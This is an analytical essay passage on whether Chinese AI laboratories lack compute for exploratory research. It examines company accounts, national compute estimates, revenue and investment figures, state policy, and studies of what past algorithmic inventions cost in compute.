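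Alibaba's deliveries may also include other laboratories' research. Wu and colleagues note that Chinese start-ups rent compute from cloud providers such as Alibaba and ByteDance. When a start-up trains a model on rented chips, that work is development, but it counts as delivery for the cloud provider. Adding up cloud companies' deliveries would therefore understate the share of China's compute that goes to research.

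In March 2026, Alibaba put its AI work under more direct commercial management by merging five units, including Qwen and its research laboratory Tongyi, into a group called Alibaba Token Hub, led by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that models process and companies charge for. Wu told staff the group's mission was to "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens". Gordon also reports that Alibaba released some of its recent models as closed models, at least at first. Users can run a closed model only through its owner or a licensed partner, so closing models brings in revenue but also increases the inference Alibaba must provide.

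These changes fit Lin's complaint but came after it, and they do not show how much compute Qwen's researchers lost or gained. Job advertisements are mixed. Qwen was hiring someone to put a voice assistant into cars, which is clearly product delivery, but Alibaba was also recruiting for robotics, wearable devices and AI for science.

### ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance probably has the heaviest consumer demand in China. Its chatbot Doubao had 100 million daily users during the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026. Gordon cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance expected to spend $23 billion on AI infrastructure.

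AI Proem's *Part II*, a newsletter article based on conversations with people in the Chinese industry, cites one person who said off the record that ByteDance had not opened its API, which would let other companies' software use its models, because its own services were already overloading its inference chips. Others said that a company like ByteDance or Baidu may have 10 to 20 times as many chips as a start-up but falls even further short of demand. This is hearsay, but it would explain how Lin could be right about the large companies even though the accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax show the opposite.

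ByteDance pursues many kinds of research despite the heavy demands of delivering products. Wu and colleagues looked at six Chinese companies and found that the two large ones, ByteDance and Alibaba, were recruiting for the widest range of research. They suggest that large companies can take bigger risks, while start-ups have to concentrate on language models. If so, a large company's laboratory could devote a small share of its compute to exploration and still explore more than a start-up that devotes a very large share. Job advertisements are weak evidence of this, because they show which subjects a company hires for, not how many chips the new staff will get. A robotics job may also involve nothing riskier than adapting a known model.

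Tencent invested $11.6 billion in 2025, about two thirds as much as Alibaba. In March 2026 it added ClawBot to WeChat, a contact that let more than a billion monthly users ask OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, to carry out tasks for them. Tencent can limit how much of this usage it pays for, but a product offered to that many people could take up almost any number of chips. Yao, who spoke at the summit about the lack of risky research in China, works at Tencent, where products may therefore compete with research for compute as much as they do at Alibaba.

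### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek and Moonshot do not publish accounts like those of Zhipu and MiniMax, but both can have their models run on other companies' chips, mainly by releasing the weights. The American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and could run it without Moonshot's chips. Cloud companies can likewise run DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek's chips. According to people who spoke to AI Proem, DeepSeek gives cloud companies such as Tencent its designs and weights before release so that they can prepare to run the models efficiently, and Tencent's cloud division pays on the order of a billion yuan for this. If this is accurate, DeepSeek earns money from its models while another company supplies much of the compute.

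DeepSeek also does little selling. Wu and colleagues found that only one of the 47 jobs it was advertising in June 2026 was in sales, and that most of its research jobs concerned language models and products built on them. It was also recruiting for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Moonshot rents compute and is building data centres too. Its commercial openings were mainly in marketing.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both use some of their compute to serve users. DeepSeek runs its own service, with many users abroad. Moonshot sells subscriptions and offered Kimi free for a week on the coding platform KiloCode, which used inference compute without bringing in revenue. Yao's praise of DeepSeek for caring less about rankings suggests that it may be the best Chinese example of a laboratory that protects research. Using little compute to serve users would let DeepSeek devote a large share to research,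 but it would not show that DeepSeek uses the rest on ideas that may fail.

### Rationing in 2026

Demand for AI in China outgrew the supply of chips soon after the summit. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) describes a "computing power panic" that began in February. Zhipu raised its API price by 83 percent in the first quarter as requests rose about 400 percent, according to Particle.news' *Zhipu Reports 132% Revenue Growth and Wider Losses in First Post-IPO Results*. By the end of August, Zhipu's average API price had doubled since the start of the year, but customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens. Alibaba and Baidu raised prices too.

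Companies also limited demand directly. People in the industry told AI Proem that some providers were slowing the growth in new users to keep their services from failing. Others made users of AI agents wait an hour or two for a result.

Raising prices and turning users away can protect compute for research, as Anthropic's limits on Claude Code did in 2025. Zhipu does not seem to have moved many chips from development to customers, since its spending on research and development rose even as customers competed for its inference. Its prepayments for computing services and similar items rose from 116 million yuan to 1.2 billion in six months, which suggests it was trying to secure compute for both development and customers.

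Chinese laboratories do not always use the same chips to serve customers and to do research. Zhipu runs much of its inference on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use such chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models. A laboratory that moves its customers to Huawei's chips frees Nvidia chips for its researchers. If it then stopped serving those customers, it would free mostly chips that the researchers could not easily use. Zhipu's cluster is small by American standards. Even if every chip equalled a Huawei Ascend 910C, the cluster would amount to about 77,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

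Some companies use the same chips to answer users during the day and train models at night, when demand falls. AI Proem calls this "tidal compute." Lin's statement that delivery takes most of the compute might therefore be true of the busiest hours but not of the whole day.

The compute shortage can still harm research. Several labs told AI Proem that serving new groups of customers takes attention and resources away from frontier work, and some prefer to let a partner build the product and supply the compute.

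### ChinaTalk's estimate of national compute by use

ChinaTalk's second estimate calculates China's compute from what the country uses. It is the only estimate here that covers every kind of company. Taken at face value, it supports Lin's claim. The table gives each use as the number of H100-equivalents it would keep running around the clock.

| Use | H100-equivalents running constantly |
|---|---|
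| Business customers' use of models | 50,000 |
| Recommendation systems in apps and shops | 30,000 |
| Surveillance, military and industrial systems | 45,000 |
| Other inference, such as chatbots and video | 112,000 |
| Training and experiments | 34,000 |

Training and experiments take about 13 percent of the total. ChinaTalk based its estimate on the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, and added 50 percent because it suspects Chinese laboratories of underreporting their use. It then assumed a number of comparable runs per year for five large laboratories, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military organisations, and allowed for failed experiments, which gave 298 million chip-hours a year. ChinaTalk also allowed about 50 million hours for research other than producing new models, such as testing new architectures. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025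 could have supplied those 50 million hours in a little over a day.

The financial accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax suggest that ChinaTalk's estimate for training is much too low. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, their combined development spending in 2025 would have paid for 185 million to 370 million chip-hours. These two start-ups would then account for most or all of the training that ChinaTalk estimates for all of China, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

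The estimate for inference also looks too low. China's National Data Administration said in March 2026 that the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day. ChinaTalk's figures for casual users imply that one H100 can process about 12.5 million tokens an hour. Even at that rate, which is far higher than the one ChinaTalk uses for business customers, 140 trillion tokens a day would require about 470,000 H100s. That is twice ChinaTalk's figure for all inference, and a third of that figure is for work that doesn't involve language models. Growth in early 2026 may explain part of the difference.

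Both parts of the estimate are too low by unknown amounts, so the 13 percent is not a reliable measure of development's share. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million chips also appears to count some idle time twice. To get from chips at work to chips installed, ChinaTalk first allowed for idle time in the inference and training clusters, which gave 558,000. It then assumed that only 20 percent of all China's chips are working at a given moment and divided by that figure. Dividing the number of chips at work by 20 percent instead would give about 1.4 million, so the close match between ChinaTalk's total and its count of chip supplies is less reassuring than it seemed.

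A national breakdown is also a poor guide to how laboratories use their compute. Police camera systems and shopping recommendations use compute that would not have gone to AI researchers anyway, and the United States has such uses too. Epoch estimates that the five leading American laboratories used well under half of the country's AI compute at the end of 2025.

ChinaTalk's projections for 2026 assume that inference grows by 2, 5 or 10 times while training stays the same. In the middle case, training's share would fall below 3 percent. Zhipu's and MiniMax's financial accounts for the first half of the year also show a shift from training to inference, but a much slower one. MiniMax's cost of sales rose 3.6 times in a year, but its research and development spending also rose 2.4 times, mainly because it bought more cloud computing for training.

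## Whether customers, investors and attitudes to risk explain more than compute

Zhipu and MiniMax spent most of their compute on development in 2025, so delivery probably did not keep them from riskier research. Yao Shunyu's explanation may fit them better than Lin's. Yao named two structural obstacles for China, the supply of advanced chips and a weak market among business customers, but thought people's willingness to take risks mattered more than either. Yao was largely right about customers, but the claim about risk is much harder to test.

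### Yao's explanation

Yao's main complaint was that too few Chinese researchers start on open problems such as long-term memory and continual learning. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao also said that Chinese laboratories pay too much attention to leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. Yao said that Claude may not come first on the programming leaderboards, yet everyone knows it is one of the most usable models. Asked about autonomous learning, Yao said the biggest difficulty was imagining what success would look like. People could easily picture a reasoning model going from 10 points to 80 on mathematics problems, but it was unclear what task would prove that a system had taught itself. This suggests that rankings might discourage risky work, because a team working on such a system has no score to show for the chips it has used.

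The other talks at the summit give this a little support. Tang and Lin both described their progress using scores on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. But American companies publish such scores too, so the habit may not be specific to China.

The later start that Yao mentioned, 2023 compared with OpenAI's 2022, is a weaker explanation, even if, as Yao said, a shared understanding of the field takes time to build. The dates can't refer to large models in general, because Tang's group turned to them in 2019, OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Lin was working on such models at Alibaba by 2021. Yao may have meant chatbots and the research that followed from them. But a one-year delay should matter less over time, so it can't easily explain a gap that Tang thought might be widening.

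Some Chinese teams have taken large risks. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Tang's laboratory paused its work on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, where it was doing well internationally, to work on large models. Moonshot developed Kimi Linear to replace the standard form of attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. Yang Zhilin told the summit that Kimi Linear beat the standard form on long tasks and ran 6 to 10 times as fast. Tang also included memory and continual learning in Zhipu's plans for 2026. These examples are consistent with Yao's claim that China may not have enough people willing to take such risks.

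Wu and colleagues found that Chinese start-ups and large companies advertised research jobs quite different from each other's, which fits Yao's remark that laboratories vary a lot within each country. But the study's list of research areas doesn't include memory or continual learning, so it can't show whether Chinese laboratories avoid the problems Yao mentioned.

Chinese laboratories also ask for much less experience in their advertisements, an average of 1.6 years compared with 5.5 at American ones. The Chinese average rises to 3.4 years when counting only advertisements that state a requirement. Tang and Lin would probably welcome this, since both think younger researchers are more willing to take risks. But if Yao is right that good research judgment develops slowly, young staff may find it harder to tell which risks are worth taking.

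### What customers pay

Yao said American businesses are more willing to pay for software, which is why many Chinese teams look for customers abroad. In its October 2026 report *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. 张 gives the underlying figures in a Chinese summary, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

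| Company | AI revenue at an annual rate, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | about $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | about $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The figures are not fully comparable. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of model access and leave out other AI business. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue but OpenAI counts only its own share, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Neither problem is likely to explain a tenfold gap.

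Chinese businesses spend much less on software than American ones. Zhao (2026), in *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, calculates that in 2024 the United States spent about $2,284 on software per employed person and China about $84. This 27-to-1 ratio exaggerates the disadvantage, because the size of the whole market matters more to a laboratory, and total American spending was only six times China's. A developer quoted in *The Realities of AI Start-ups in 2025* called launching products in China "a loss-making endeavor", but some companies do not depend mainly on the home market. MiniMax earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue abroad, although Zhipu earned less than 10 percent there.

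Chinese consumers are not obviously less willing to pay for AI apps. About 6 percent of the people using MiniMax's apps in 2025 paid for them, compared with about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users, but MiniMax's customers paid less. A standard plan for its video generator costs as little as 55 yuan, or about $8, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. MiniMax's gross margin was under 5 percent on its consumer apps and 69 percent on its services for developers and businesses, the customers Yao thought hardest to win in China.

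Yao's account of why Americans pay for the best model could explain much of the revenue gap, because a laboratory only slightly behind in quality could earn far less. Suppose a worker earning $200,000 a year has ten tasks to do each day. The best model can do eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six, but the worker doesn't know in advance which ones the weaker model will get wrong, so they have to check all its work. The better model may then be worth $200 a month when the weaker one sells for $50 or $20.

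Prices differ even more than this example suggests. Most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for between $0.04 and $0.50, while the strongest version of Claude costs $2 to $4, according to *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). A Chinese company that charged a tenth of the price could do as much work for its customers as an American one and earn only a tenth of the revenue.

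Releasing model weights further lowers Chinese laboratories' revenue, because other companies can then sell access to the same models. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash in August 2026, when it put the model on the marketplace OpenRouter. A day later 12 other companies were selling access to it there, and within three weeks 26 were, eight of them at lower prices than Zhipu's. 张 reports that Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 percent while total use of the model grew.

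### What investors will fund

Lin told the summit that wealthy people in China prefer safe things, and the investment figures for 2025 seemed to support this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that private investors put 23 times as much into AI in the United States as in China. The sums were $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, which cautions that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. Zhao gives a ratio of 12 to 1 for 2024.

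Chinese investors became much bolder in 2026. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months, against about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. These figures come from the research firm Rhodium Group, as reported in *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) on the Chinese portal iFeng (凤凰网). The comparison slightly overstates the increase, because the 2026 total includes sales of shares to the public.

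Investors also pay more for a dollar of Chinese revenue. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports Rhodium's estimates that DeepSeek is worth 163 times its yearly revenue, Moonshot 50 times, OpenAI 34 times and Anthropic 21 times. DeepSeek's multiple assumes revenue of around $500 million. With Epoch's figure of about $1 billion, it would be roughly 74, which is still very high. Investors may expect fast growth from proven methods, so the multiples are poor evidence of an appetite for risky research. But these investors don't seem cautious, since they are supporting MiniMax, for example, while it spends two and a half times its revenue on research and development.

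Lin's own career is a better test. Lin left Alibaba in March 2026 after what AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* describes as a clash with the chief executive, who wanted to push commercialisation while Lin believed in open release. By June, investors had valued Lin's new laboratory at $2 billion, though it had no product, revenue or announced name. 凤凰网's *今年最火90后* (2026) reports that the investment firms HSG and Gaorong put in $100 million each and Tencent $20 million, and that the laboratory would work on robots and on world models, which predict how the physical world behaves. Dina's *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (2026) reports that a Shanghai state fund also invested.

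Five months after Lin's remark, wealthy Chinese investors were backing Lin's own risky project. But they may have been following other investors, since World Labs and AMI Labs, two companies founded by famous researchers, had already raised about $1 billion each for similar work. The $220 million from HSG, Gaorong and Tencent is also much less than the $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised in the United States without a product.

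### DeepSeek as an exception

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory Yao praised, and paid for it out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Until 2026 DeepSeek was known for raising no outside capital, having no plans to list its shares and making little effort to commercialise, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*. It was short of advanced chips, like every other Chinese laboratory, but no outside investor could press it for quick revenue. If Yao is right that DeepSeek works differently, a patient owner can change how a laboratory does research even without more chips.

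The example supports less of Yao's argument than it seems to, because a laboratory can ignore rankings and still choose problems that others have already shown can be solved. DeepSeek chose such a problem when it developed R1 after OpenAI had released o1.

DeepSeek has also become less of an exception. It raised its first outside money in 2026, partly to give staff shares as competitors went public and partly to develop better models. China Money Network reports that DeepSeek was preparing for a possible listing in Shanghai. However, WireScreen (2026) reports that the terms of the June round left voting control with Liang, and puts Liang's economic interest in the company at 81.6 percent.

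### Cause and effect

Chips, money and attitudes to risk probably affect one another. A team that has never had spare chips may learn to avoid experiments that could fail. Cautious investors may be the reason a company has few chips. Weak revenue could cause both problems, since a company that earns little can't buy many chips or afford many failures. Each explanation implies a different outcome if advanced chips suddenly became easy for Chinese companies to buy.

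| Main cause of cautious research | What would happen if advanced chips were easy to buy |
|---|---|
| Scarce chips | The same teams would soon start more unproven projects |
| Cautious investors | Companies would leave many of the chips unbought |
| Weak revenue | Companies would use new chips to win customers, and exploratory research would grow only after sales did |
| Researchers' attitudes | Laboratories would train larger versions of proven models |

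Investors' caution doesn't seem to explain why the big companies were short of chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) found that Tencent's capital spending fell gradually in 2025 because it had difficulty getting AI chips, while Alibaba could make its own chips and had better access to data centres abroad. As supply improved in 2026, Rhodium projected that 13 Chinese companies would double their spending on AI infrastructure to $139 billion, still only 15 to 20 percent of the American level.

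At this pace the big companies are starting to run short of money too. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together generated 170 billion yuan of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in 2025, but spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in during the first half of 2026. American cloud companies also spent more than they took in, and covered the gap by borrowing $163 billion in six months, mainly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies depend on bank loans and share sales rather than bonds, so a fall in share prices could hurt them more. Rhodium concludes that shortages of both chips and finance limit Chinese investment.

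Weak revenue is partly a result of scarce chips. A company without enough chips to serve its customers turns some of them away, and one that can't train the best model has to charge much less, if Yao is right about how Americans choose. Low revenue then leaves less money for chips. But revenue alone doesn't determine how much companies invest. By Rhodium's figures, Chinese companies are spending about $13 on AI infrastructure for each dollar their main developers earn from models in a year. In the United States the figure is about $8, and it would be lower if it counted Google's revenue from models as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

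The start-ups offer a partial test, because in 2026 they obtained far more money while advanced chips stayed scarce. Zhipu listed its shares in January, but it spent only about a third more on research and development in the first half of the year than in the same period a year earlier. If money had been the only obstacle, spending would probably have risen more. Some of the new money came too late to affect those accounts, so the second half of 2026 will be a better guide.

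This evidence doesn't show whether Chinese laboratories are cautious because chips are scarce or because of their researchers' attitudes. Separating the two causes would require a Chinese laboratory with plenty of chips and few customers, and there doesn't seem to be one. Lin's new laboratory has no customers but probably has few chips, and ByteDance has many of both. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly struggled to get compute for unusual projects, which suggests that having plenty of chips isn't enough for a laboratory to support risky research.

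### Proposed remedies and Chinese policy in 2026

Tang thought the government could help give risk-taking researchers more time to innovate. He also told researchers to persist even if conditions never became ideal. Li Guangmi called for more capital and for enough compute to let young researchers use chips for three to five years. Li said China might then have three to five researchers of its own like Ilya Sutskever.

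State money has since reached some of the people they had in mind. The Shanghai fund invested in Lin's laboratory, and China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that state funds and related institutions provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026.

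It is less clear that this money is patient enough for risky research. State investors often use guidance funds, which channel public money towards industries the government wants to build up. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that the terms attached to state funding now have a disproportionate influence on what companies build. Rhodium expects state-led investment to remain focused on chips rather than leading laboratories. Zhao says guidance funds have historically paid out only about half of the money committed to them. However, Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* finds that government venture funds tend to back companies that have produced less software than those backed by private funds, and that these companies then grow faster. State investors may therefore be more willing than private ones to support a company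 before it has proved itself.

China is also trying to increase the supply of compute. In June it planned to spend $295 billion on data centres across the country, according to China Money Network's *China to Invest $295 Billion in Nationwide Data Center Expansion* (2026). Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026) reports that the national planning agency discussed integrating the country's computing capacity in August. Local governments offer vouchers that cover up to 80 percent of a company's cloud computing costs. The vouchers come closest to what Li wanted, because a small team can spend them on experiments, but a company can also spend them on serving customers. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, however, reduce the supply of compute.

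The government can do less about demand. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* notes that state capital can pay for data centres and fundamental research but can't guarantee that customers will pay for AI services. Laboratories are trying to earn more from the models they give away. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that requires larger companies selling access to the model to sign a commercial agreement. It was reportedly seeking up to 30 percent of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would make from those sales. Moonshot may find the licence hard to enforce, because American copyright law generally requires a human author and a model's weights are produced by an automated process.

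## Whether finding a new paradigm takes a great deal of compute

Judging by past inventions, testing one promising idea usually takes little compute. Finding that idea among many failures and proving that it works in a large model can take a lot. This partly supports premise 4, that using compute for exploratory research raises the chance of finding the next paradigm. Extra chips help most when a laboratory has more good ideas than it can test. If good ideas are scarcer than chips, Yao's complaint about caution matters more than Lin's about compute.

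### Scarcity and "intelligence efficiency"

Lin said that rich laboratories can waste chips while poor ones have to optimise. According to ChinaTalk's translation, Lin also saw a chance for Chinese teams to design a model and its chip together.

According to Geopolitechs, Tang proposed judging research by its "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of resources, and called brute-force scaling the dumbest way to make models more intelligent.

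OpenAI's record gives this some support. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, so for a time a newer method produced gains that larger pretraining runs had not.

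Intelligence efficiency has a weakness as a guide to who will win, though, because it ignores how much each laboratory has to spend. A hypothetical laboratory that gains two points of capability per million dollars would gain 20 points from $10 million, while one half as efficient would gain 100 points from $100 million. Efficient methods also spread, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from a trick.

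The same essay describes how scarcity might encourage risk. A company about to start an enormous training run could lose a lot if an untested design fails, so it may keep to a proven one. A company short of chips has more reason to try a new design that could save a lot of compute. This need not contradict Yao's complaint about caution, because a laboratory can take a risk on a new design while working on a problem already known to be solvable.

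Some American companies are short of compute too. Magic, a start-up that wants to automate AI research, says it had to rely on better algorithms because it didn't have 100,000 chips. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that its model matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. If laboratories with little compute have an advantage in efficiency, American start-ups can have it too.

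Epoch AI nonetheless expects labs with more compute to innovate faster, because Google and OpenAI developed the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. That record is some evidence that compute helps, but those companies could also pay for the best researchers, and the record can't separate the two effects. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

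### What past inventions cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

The experiments behind the Transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed could repeat them all in less than two days. The item on the list that used the most compute, a method for predicting several words at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ operations, nearly 10,000 times as many. About half of the 36 items needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half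 needed no more hardware than eight H100s.

Barnett's figures for all 36 add up to roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At $2 an hour for H100s running at a quarter of peak speed, that much computing would cost about $3.3 million. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do it in about an hour. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on development other than final training runs. Even allowing for data generation and product work, the reported experiments are a very small part of what a leading laboratory does.

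Much of the difference must be work that no paper describes. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failures, earlier work that the inventions built on, and most later tests in larger models. If the missing work cost a hundred times as much as the published experiments, a mid-sized Chinese laboratory such as Zhipu could have afforded a decade of inventions. They would have cost about $330 million, slightly less than Zhipu would spend on development compute in one year at its 2025 rate.

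Excluding inventions that took almost no computation, the number of operations used per invention grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, which would cost about $2.2 million at the same prices. The leading companies' compute has been growing at least as fast, so it is not obvious that they are finding it harder to supply the compute for new ideas.

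Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. That conclusion seems reasonable for improvements to pretraining, but Barnett's list leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced the second paradigm, and everything closed laboratories have kept secret. Nearly all the items on the list also made an existing method better or more efficient rather than introducing a new paradigm.

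#### Chinese and university inventions

Barnett classified 22 of the 36 inventions as coming from the United States alone and six as coming from China. DeepSeek developed five of those six. Barnett warns that the Chinese share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work and one of the two models studied was DeepSeek's.

The Chinese inventions did not take especially little compute to develop. Only seven inventions on the list took more than 10²³ operations, and three of those were DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's methods save compute for whoever uses them, but developing them took a lot of it, because the company first tested them in fairly large models.

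Seven of the 36 came from universities, which supports Tang's hope that they can contribute. One is FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention in a Transformer. Its inventors used hardware equal to two or three H100s. Tang said companies once had a thousand times as many chips as universities and now have perhaps ten times as many. The current ratio can't apply to the largest companies, since a university would then have about 174,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of OpenAI's stock. Tang spoke of companies with tens of thousands of chips, so he probably meant universities with a few thousand. A few thousand chips would be enough to repeat the experiments behind any invention on Barnett's list.

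### Ideas whose benefit grows with scale

A small experiment is useful only if its result also holds in a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested when such results hold. They express the benefit of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C ÷ f(C), the gain is f(C).

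For many methods f is roughly constant, so a test in a small model shows how much the method would help a large one. For others f grows with C, because the new method's errors fall faster as compute increases. Suppose errors, measured above the lowest level possible, fall in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a. The gain then grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). With invented values of 0.06 for a and 0.08 for b, 10,000 times more compute makes the gain ten times larger. A method that barely helps in a small test could therefore greatly improve a large model.

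Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, removing or replacing one modern component at a time. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold, and together they improved it less than tenfold. The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gave an efficiency gain of about 350 times.

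A second change that also mattered more at scale concerned how developers divide compute between making a model bigger and training it on more text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 that favoured bigger models. Researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which size and text grow in equal proportion. The correction made almost no difference to the efficiency of training small models, but improved it about 3.7 times at the scale of 2023. The correction and the Transformer together account for 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

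They conclude that limits on compute could hinder the discovery of new methods as well as their use. The history of the scaling laws supports this. Kaplan's team went wrong partly because its models were small, and DeepMind's correction took 1.05 × 10²³ operations, about 2,600 times as many as the Transformer took. The Transformer's history supports the opposite view, because its inventors could see its advantage on eight chips, even though most of the benefit came later.

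Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments also weaken their conclusion. None of their models had more than 29 million parameters, yet the difference between LSTMs and Transformers was visible. A laboratory can sometimes discover that a benefit grows with scale by training a few small models of different sizes and comparing how quickly each design improves. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won. A team in 2017 would have had to trust an extrapolation to models that needed at least 10,000 times more compute than its tests, and over that range a small error in the estimated rate of improvement produces a large error in the prediction.

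It isn't clear which inventions belong in which group. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) counts mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, among the advances that depend on compute, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold gain, based on earlier research.

Some problems appear only in a large system. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of the public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of only 3.7. They think the main value of research on model design was making larger amounts of compute usable, because training on more chips tends to become unstable, run out of memory or slow down. One method on Barnett's list, which divides training among many chips, took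 almost no computation to develop but needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s. A team without a large cluster can't easily test such a method, and may never run into the problem it solves.

### From the Transformer to Kimi Linear

Google's researchers introduced the Transformer for translation. The paradigm that Li Guangmi called pretraining also required someone to show that the same design kept improving with more text and more parameters, which OpenAI did with GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, each much larger than the last. Showing this took far more compute than coming up with the design. If the next paradigm develops the same way, a small laboratory could have the idea, and a large one could be the first to show how much it improves with scale.

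OpenAI's o1 did begin a paradigm. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of faster progress in three of them, driven by reasoning models. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train o1. Epoch AI speculatively estimates 4 × 10²⁵ operations for the whole model, assuming OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. Epoch has elsewhere assumed that the reasoning training added 1 to 30 percent to the compute of the underlying model. The reasoning training would then have taken 4 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about $1 million to $27 million at the same prices as before. The true cost may be higher, because chips tend to run less efficiently in reinforcement learning and the estimate excludes the failed attempts that came first.

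Most of o1's compute therefore went into the model it started from. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. In 2024 few companies had a strong enough model. Anyone can now download one, so this kind of discovery depends much less on a laboratory's own pretraining budget. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1, which reproduced the approach, took about a tenth as much compute as o1.

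DeepSeek's best-known inventions, which other laboratories can also use, made existing paradigms more efficient but did not give models a new way to improve. Its multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about earlier words, so that serving long texts takes less memory. Developing it took about 1.56 × 10²³ operations, or $350,000 of H100 time. DeepSeek also introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the average. This removes the need to train a second model to judge how well the first is doing.

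Moonshot's use of Muon shows that a small test can lead to a large saving in training data. Muon is an optimiser, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Muon was a contribution to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Moonshot and Zhipu later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Yang Zhilin told the summit that Muon doubled the amount Moonshot's models learned from a given quantity of text. Making Muon work in Kimi K2 took many more than eight chips, and Moonshot had to use a method called QK-Clip to deal with unstable training before it could complete the trillion-parameter model.

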